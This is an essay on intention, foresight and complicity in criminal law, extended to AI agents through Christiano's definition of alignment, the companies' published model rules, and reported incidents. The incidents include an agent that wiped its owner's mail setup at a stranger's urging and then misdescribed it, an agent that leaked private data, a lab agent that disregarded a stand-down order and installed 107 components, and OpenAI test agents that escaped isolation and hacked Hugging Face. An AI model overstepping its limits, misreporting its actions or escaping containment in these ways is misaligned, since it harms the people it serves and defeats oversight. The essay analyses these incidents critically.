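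Westen (2013), in *The Significance of Transferred Intent*, finds that people's confidence in Smith's guilt depends on whether White was a victim Smith could reasonably have foreseen, and whether the threat that harmed White was of the same kind as the one Smith directed at Black. Neither the fiction nor the plain reading explains why these factors should matter. Westen thinks the explanation lies in why results matter in criminal law at all. He once accepted Husak's solution and now doubts it for this reason.

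Husak wants courts to sentence Smith as severely as a murderer without pretending that his intention to kill Black transferred to White. He disagrees with the "purists", who would convict Smith only of attempting to murder Black and of some lesser homicide, such as manslaughter, against White. In his counterexample, Arthur sees two people he wants dead standing close together and fires one bullet at each, but each bullet hits the other person. By the purists' reasoning, Arthur is not a murderer because he killed neither person intentionally, even though he meant to kill both and did.

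A purist has an answer that Husak doesn't consider. Arthur killed each of his victims and intended to kill each of them, so even the first formula holds. The deaths just didn't happen the way he planned. Such differences can matter, as when a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. But two crossed bullets depart much less from the plan, so a purist could convict Arthur without convicting Smith.

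### The victim who drops out

Tomlin (2022), in *Accidentally Killing on Purpose*, thinks that Husak pays too much attention to the sentence an offender receives. A conviction also labels what the offender did. English judges can already impose a life sentence for attempted murder or manslaughter, yet English lawyers still use transferred malice, so they presumably use it to call Smith a murderer, not just to imprison him for longer. But "Smith murdered White" leaves out Black, whom Smith tried to kill. The state uses Smith's crime against Black to convict him of a different crime against White.

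Many courts convict Smith of both the murder of White and the attempted murder of Black. Tomlin suspects that this counts one intention twice. Stark (2023) examines the practice in *Recycled Malice* and finds no convincing justification for it. In one of his examples, a man sets fire to his neighbour's house at night to kill her, and she dies along with three guests he knew nothing about. If the law counts his intention again for each guest, he has committed four murders. People who are quite sure that Smith should be convicted tend to be less sure that this man committed four murders.

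Restricting each intention to a single use would avoid that result, but it would also mean ignoring either the bystander's death or the attempt on the intended victim. This is another form of the problem Binding raised for the majority. An intention to kill one person can be a reason to blame someone for several deaths, but a court can't tell from it how many of those deaths he intended.

Stark also explains why the doctrine once seemed indispensable. Edward Coke, the seventeenth-century judge, argued that without it so horrible an offence would go unpunished. In his day there was no general law against attempts, so a court that could not convict Smith over White might not have been able to convict him of anything. A court today can convict him of attempted murder and manslaughter, which together describe what he did more accurately than murder does and account for both victims. The main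 drawback is that most people, including Husak, feel the result is too lenient, and it would be if judges gave Smith the usual sentence for either offence.

### "At any cost"

Rosahl said whom he wanted dead, but other people say what they want and leave the method open. In *People v Luparello* (1986), a Californian named Luparello wanted to trace his former lover, who had left him and married someone else. He thought Mark Martin, a friend of her new husband, might know where she was. Luparello told some friends that he wanted the information "at any cost". They visited Martin, but he told them nothing. The next evening some of them went back without Luparello, lured Martin outside and shot him dead. The jury convicted Luparello of murder, and an appeal court upheld the verdict.

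It did so under the rule on *natural and probable consequences*. A person who encourages or helps with one crime, such as an assault, is also guilty of any further crime his associates commit if it is a natural and probable consequence of the first. Prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person in Luparello's position would have foreseen Martin's death, but not that Luparello himself wanted it or had thought about the possibility. *The Natural and Probable Consequence Rule in Complicity*, an article on Israel's version of the rule, contrasts it with the law of jurisdictions that convict a participant only if he contemplated the further crime.

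When Luparello said "at any cost", he authorised any means of *getting the information*, but not everything. Killing Martin was neither required by Luparello's purpose nor a way of achieving it, since a dead man can't tell anyone where a woman lives. If Martin had died while the friends were beating him to make him talk, the order would have covered at least the beating. People also say "at any cost" when they mean only that they are very keen, and the babysitter's case suggests asking what these friends could reasonably have taken Luparello to mean. Perhaps they took him to mean that he would not mind some violence.

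So his order did not cover the killing, but he may still be answerable for it, as the arsonist was for the red house next door. He sent a group of friends to put pressure on a stranger, and removed whatever restraint they might have felt. The appeal court thought that people who start such events should be responsible for the harms they could have foreseen. Groups go further than their members planned, and prosecutors can rarely prove what someone who stayed at home was thinking.

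The objection to the rule is that it can make someone a murderer without malice of his own. If Luparello had killed Martin himself through carelessness, he would not have been a murderer, because murder required malice. Under the rule he became one because someone else had malice and he had failed to foresee it. Justice Wiener, one of the appeal judges, agreed with the result only because precedent bound him, and objected that punishment should be proportional to the defendant's own state of mind. Juries must also still decide which description of the outcome had to be foreseeable. It was foreseeable that somebody might get hurt, but less clearly foreseeable that the friends would come back the next day and shoot their only source.

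California's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that prosecutors could no longer use the rule to prove premeditated first-degree murder. In 2018 the legislature passed SB 1437, which bars courts from attributing malice to someone solely because he took part in a crime. This ended the rule for murder and let people already in prison ask for a new sentence. A 2021 law gave the same right to people convicted of attempted murder under the rule, and to some convicted of manslaughter. The rule still applies to crimes such as robbery and assault.

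If Luparello stood trial today, prosecutors would have to prove that he himself acted with malice. They could try to show that he wanted Martin killed, or that he knowingly encouraged an act dangerous to life and did not care about the danger. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court added that a helper must know that the killer intends to do the life-endangering act itself, such as the shooting, and must intend to help with it. "At any cost" would still matter to the jury as evidence of what Luparello had in mind, but no longer as the start of a chain of events that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

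### Foresight and intention in *Jogee*

English judges used a stricter test than California's, at least on paper. From 1985, someone who joined in one crime was guilty of a murder committed during it if he himself had foreseen that his companion might kill or seriously injure somebody with the intent that murder requires. It was not enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen this, but the defendant did not have to want the killing or think it likely.

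Together with transferred malice, this could make someone guilty of murder for a shot fired at him. In 2007 Armel Gnango exchanged shots in a car park with a man in a red bandana. The man fired at Gnango, missed, and killed a passer-by, Magda Pniewska. As Tomlin recounts, the gunman's intention to kill Gnango transferred to Pniewska, making the gunman her murderer. Gnango had taken part in the gunfight, so he was guilty of her murder too. The Court of Appeal quashed Gnango's murder conviction, but in 2011 the UK Supreme Court restored it. Its judges disagreed about whether Gnango was a helper or one of the principal offenders.

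Ameen Jogee, the defendant in *R v Jogee* (2016), had stood near the door of a house in Leicester, waving a bottle and urging on his friend Mohammed Hirsi, who stabbed a man to death inside with a kitchen knife. The judge told the jury that they could convict Jogee of murder if he had realised that Hirsi might use the knife with intent to cause serious harm, and they did. The Supreme Court held that this rule, adopted in 1985, was a mistake. Foreseeing what a companion may do is evidence, sometimes strong evidence, that one intends to help him do it, but it does not amount to that intention.

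The intention can still be conditional. Bank robbers who take guns and hope not to use them may intend that one of them should shoot if a guard resists, much as Holloway's accomplice did. Someone who joins in an attack without that intention is guilty of manslaughter if a death results and any reasonable person would have seen a risk of some harm. He escapes a manslaughter conviction only if his companion does something so far outside what anyone could have expected that his own part becomes mere background. So the judges kept a test of foreseeability for manslaughter but not for murder. At a retrial that September, the jury acquitted Jogee of murder and convicted him of manslaughter.

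The ruling has freed few people convicted before it. The Court of Appeal decided later in 2016 that anyone appealing out of time must show a "substantial injustice", and that it is not enough for the trial judge to have explained the law as it then stood. The High Court of Australia and Hong Kong's highest court rejected the change that year and kept the older rule. Their judges thought that a person who carries on with a violent crime, knowing that a companion may commit murder, is guilty enough to count as a murderer himself.

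That position is stronger than California's old rule, since it relies on what the defendant actually knew. But people can foresee something and firmly oppose it. Suppose Luparello had known that one of his friends had a violent temper, and had made him promise to leave his gun at home. Demanding that promise would prove that Luparello foresaw a shooting. It could help convict him of murder under the Australian rule, but after *Jogee* an English jury could treat it as evidence that he never intended a shooting.

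## An AI assistant that tries to do what its user wants

The hired killer, the babysitter and the captain were all people, but people now also give orders to AI agents, which are programs that can send email, edit files and run commands for their users. These orders are as brief as the ones people give each other, and the agent often carries them out in circumstances the user knows nothing about.

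### Apples and oranges

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the terms de dicto and de re to say what a good assistant of this kind would be. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI, A, *aligned* with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In his example, A goes out to buy apples in the belief that H is fond of them, but H would rather have oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on the reading:

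∃x (H wants A to run errand x and A is trying to run x)

A is trying to make it true that ∃x (H wants A to run errand x and A runs x)

The first is false because H doesn't want A to buy apples. The second is true, and it is all that Christiano's definition requires. By that definition, the nephew who opened the wedding gift was aligned with his aunt.

An assistant can also be aligned de re but not de dicto. A shopping program whose maker earns a commission on oranges might buy oranges for everyone. It would buy what H wants, but it would also buy oranges for a customer who had asked for pears. An assistant that is aligned de dicto but mistakenly buys H something else would switch to oranges as soon as it learned of its mistake, so the de dicto reading is a better guide to what an assistant will do next.

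Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or not realise that the employer would mind it. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned, because the definition concerns motives. Christiano thinks the de re reading would also be defensible. He prefers the narrower de dicto reading because the de re reading includes many problems that he considers much less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques.

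The definition therefore leaves out results. An aligned AI could do serious harm through ignorance, and Christiano allows that it might build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. He admits that "trying" is also imprecise when applied to a machine. We can't assume that an AI is trying to do whatever its training rewarded. Evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, but people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible.

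An assistant that doesn't know which fruit to buy can ask. Christiano says that an aligned AI would decide whether to ask by considering how much the choice matters to the user, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. It could get this wrong too, and not ask when it should have.

### Users who are wrong about what they value

In the comments on the post, a reader raised the case of a user who misunderstands her own values and so wants something harmful. An AI that tried to do it for her would be aligned by Christiano's definition, but not in the sense used by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that had applied the word to systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals.

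Christiano replied that doing what the user wants is a beneficial goal, even if the AI takes some harmful steps towards it by mistake. It would be unreasonable to require every step to be harmless, since that would take perfect knowledge of the facts. But in the reader's example the mistake is the user's, so the AI need not be mistaken about anything.

When pressed by the reader, Christiano said that he uses "want" in an idealised sense that is hard to define. For him, "what she truly values" only adds emphasis to "what she wants". The reader answered that in everyday speech both "want" and "value" refer to what someone currently thinks she wants, so people who heard that Christiano's research was going well might overestimate progress on the harder problem of finding out what is really good for users. Christiano offered to call his subject "de dicto value alignment" when he needed to be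 more precise.

His answer saves the definition but leaves much of the difficulty in the word "want". Suppose a man who is furious with his daughter tells an AI to draft a will that leaves her nothing. He wants this in the everyday sense, but he may not want it in the idealised sense if he would feel differently once he had calmed down. An AI that acted on its guess about how he would feel then, and quietly left the daughter in the will, would be like the babysitter who replaces the game with violin practice. It would do better to mention that he might regret the change and then draft what he asked for. Christiano acknowledges this gap in his post, where he describes working out the meaning of "what H wants" as part of the alignment problem.

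### Published rules for Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to train its Claude models and describes it as the final authority on its vision for them. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. For instance, someone who asks Claude to halve the length of a letter announcing a meeting presumably still wants it to include the meeting time.

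Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should, as a strong default, help people on their own terms. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about their long-term well-being, and whether a user relies on Claude too much depends partly on whether she would endorse that reliance on reflection. The constitution therefore uses both the everyday and the idealised senses of "want", though the everyday sense normally determines what Claude does.

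OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its wording. If the instruction is unclear, the model should weigh the consequences of guessing wrong against the inconvenience of asking, much as Christiano suggested. Checking matters most before an action that is expensive or hard to undo. Anthropic likewise tells Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions, because a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

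Both companies also restrict whose instructions count. If a user shows Claude an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email, not as orders. OpenAI ranks the people who may instruct a model. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, describes this ranking as a five-level chain of command.

These rules closely resemble the Restatement's rule that an agent should read instructions as a reasonable person in the same position would. They describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model may not always follow them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section to the Model Spec headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and following that advice would have helped in the next case.

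### The secret in the mailbox

Early in 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of AI agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven resulting cases. The paper uses "believed" and "refused" only as shorthand for what an agent did and reported, and makes no claims about the agent's inner experience.

One of the agents, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris and ran on Kimi K2.5. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes that model, so neither company's rules applied to Ash. Another researcher, Natalie, had no authority over Ash. She asked whether it could keep a secret. It agreed, within limits, and she gave it a made-up password. Ash then revealed that there was a secret, but not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email.

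Ash couldn't delete emails because it had no tool for doing so. It suggested some partial solutions, but Natalie kept pressing. Ash looked for other methods and found that it could reset its whole email account on the machine where it ran. Natalie told it to do so, but it kept looking and then offered the reset again as a "nuclear" option. She approved, then confirmed when it checked once more. Ash wiped its email setup and announced that the reset was complete.

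Chris wrote, "You broke my toy", and had to reinstall the mail software by hand, though installing it the first time had already taken a lot of work. He could also still see Natalie's email on the website of Proton, the email provider, because Ash had removed only its own connection to the account.

Natalie had asked Ash to delete one email to keep a password secret. Ash treated the reset as necessary for this, but it wasn't necessary and didn't protect the secret. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have told Natalie to change her password, which would have made the email harmless without any loss to Chris. The loss of the mail setup was a mere consequence of the reset.

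Whether someone foresaw a consequence depends on how it is described. Ash had called the reset "nuclear", so both Ash and Natalie had notice that it was drastic. The researchers think Ash failed to consider that its owner would also lose the use of the mail. Apparently neither Ash nor Natalie expected the email to survive.

The next day, Chris asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which revealed the existence of the secret it had wiped its mail to protect. It presented the episode as proof that it would "refuse harmful requests even from authority figures", but it had carried out a harmful request from someone with no authority. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing Natalie's password, which it had not done. The same reset had now been described as keeping a secret, breaking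 a toy and committing a theft.

Ash asked twice before doing something destructive, but it asked Natalie, and the mail setup was Chris's. Christiano's definition has the same gap, because it refers to a single H and does not determine which of them H should be. Ash behaved like an assistant that was aligned de dicto if H is Natalie, since it was doing its best, though clumsily, to give her what she wanted, but not if H is Chris.

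The researchers tested early-stage software and set out to find failures, but did not measure how often they occur. The agents also resisted some attempts to make them fail, for instance by refusing to help fake the sender of an email. So the study shows that an agent can fail in this way when somebody pushes it, but not that agents usually do.

In another of their cases, the result depended on how the request was worded. An agent called Jarvis managed a mailbox in which one email contained the owner's Social Security number. A researcher who was not the owner asked for the number, and Jarvis refused. When he asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. Sending that email *was* sending the number, but Jarvis refused only when the request mentioned the number.

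### "Continué"

Sometimes it is unclear whether a remark is an instruction. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reports an incident at a university laboratory that used six AI agents in its daily work. The main agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had recommended installing a software tool immediately. A second agent, responsible for oversight, objected, and the head of the laboratory agreed to wait. The oversight agent told the main agent to "stand down", and the main agent acknowledged the message.

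Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion, then asked whether there were any insights from the day. The main agent replied that the tool would solve a problem with the laboratory's system. The head answered "continué", from the Spanish for "continue", which the head usually used to mean "keep talking". The agent wrote, "with your approval, I will proceed to install", and started installing without waiting for an answer.

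When one command failed, the assistant tried a more powerful one. Within twelve minutes it had installed 107 unauthorised components, overwritten the register of its 17 existing skills and tried to run a command that needed administrator rights, but the system blocked that command. It stopped when the head of the laboratory noticed and told it to.

Cuadros and Maiga accept that "continué" was ambiguous in that conversation. A reasonable human assistant might have wondered whether it meant "go ahead", but would also have remembered the order to stand down and known that the remark was too slight to cancel it. Saying "with your approval" does not help if the assistant acts before finding out whether it has that approval.

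The agent had conflicting standing instructions to ask first about anything it was uncertain of and to be resourceful before asking. Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the forwarded thread made the general advice to be resourceful outweigh the specific order not to install the tool. They offer this as a description of what happened rather than a proven cause, which a single incident could not establish. The agent had worked with the same access for about two weeks without doing anything comparable.

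They recommend that software, and not just a message, should enforce a decision like the one to stand down. Software enforcement would not make agents better at interpreting what people say, but it would have blocked the installation however the agent interpreted "continué". It works only for dangers that somebody has thought of in advance, as the laboratory had done here six hours earlier.

### Agency law without a second person

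Chris could have dismissed a human assistant in Ash's place, and perhaps made them pay for the damage. Kolt, who applies agency law to software, gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any website, how often it must report back, whether it may pass work on to other agents, or who is liable if somebody gets hurt.

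People who hire human agents have faced the same problems for centuries. The agent often knows things the principal doesn't, has to use discretion, may be disloyal and may delegate the work. Kolt uses agency law and the economic theory of delegation to describe these problems precisely and look for principles that might help with them.

The comparison has limits. Agency in the Restatement's sense requires two consenting persons, and an AI agent is not a legal person, so the rules can serve as a model for new ones but don't apply to it as they stand. The usual ways of controlling agents, such as bonuses, monitoring and lawsuits, also suit software badly. A fine, for instance, doesn't deter a program that owns nothing. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret.

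The incident at the laboratory supports his doubt about monitoring. The main agent did its damage in twelve minutes. The oversight agent found one unauthorised package about eighteen hours later and removed it, but missed the other 107 components, which were found only in a detailed review days later.

Since the program can't pay, some person or company has to. For the broken mailbox, the candidates include Natalie, who approved the reset; Chris, who ran an agent with an incomplete set of tools; and the makers of the software and the model. Natalie's part seems the largest, because she twice approved a step she had been told was drastic, on somebody else's account. But most users will never find out who gave their agent a bad instruction. Kolt argues for new technical and legal arrangements that would make AI agents' activities visible and assign liability for them.

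### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs in two lawsuits are now asking the courts in San Francisco to hold OpenAI responsible.

A nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the first lawsuit in September. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the group argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". It relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. Under that section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, someone who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend a claim by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the 1570s, Archer escaped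 conviction because Saunders alone had chosen to let his daughter eat the poisoned apple. A developer in California cannot make the equivalent argument about its software, so a court need not decide whether the software chose anything.

The section removes only that defence. Developers may still bring evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was at fault. The nonprofit must also prove its own case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit accuses OpenAI of breaking a computer crime law by "knowingly" accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. OpenAI knowingly ran the agents, and they did get into those systems, but it does not follow that OpenAI knew it was causing that access. Oedipus, similarly, knew he was striking a man but not that the man was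 his father. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The state's own suit followed on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

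As with the two burning ships, a court will have to decide under which description the attack was foreseeable. The state points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This proves little by itself, since a general warning about cyberattacks covers almost any of them. The state also alleges that OpenAI knew its models often take destructive and deceptive steps to complete a task, and that during testing it removed safeguards that it keeps in its public products. Its most specific allegation is that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If the state can prove this, OpenAI had reason to expect something very similar to what happened.

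The state adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Only incidents that OpenAI knew about, or should have known about, before July can show that it should have foreseen the attack, and some came to light afterwards.

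OpenAI would find it hard to argue that this was a different kind of harm from the one it was guarding against. The factory had no reason to think that a cover sliding into the cyanide would cause an eruption, whereas OpenAI isolated its agents to stop them from reaching the internet and interfering with other people's computers. The court is therefore more likely to have to decide whether the isolation and monitoring were good enough. After the attack, OpenAI said it was making its test environments more isolated, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring. This suggests better precautions were possible, though the need for a precaution is often clearer after an accident.

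The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of any money OpenAI obtained through them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. In its reply, quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI refers to "misaligned model activity" and says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, and strengthened its safeguards. It also complains that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That might help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but if the laboratories had identified the problem before July, the attack is also easier to call foreseeable.
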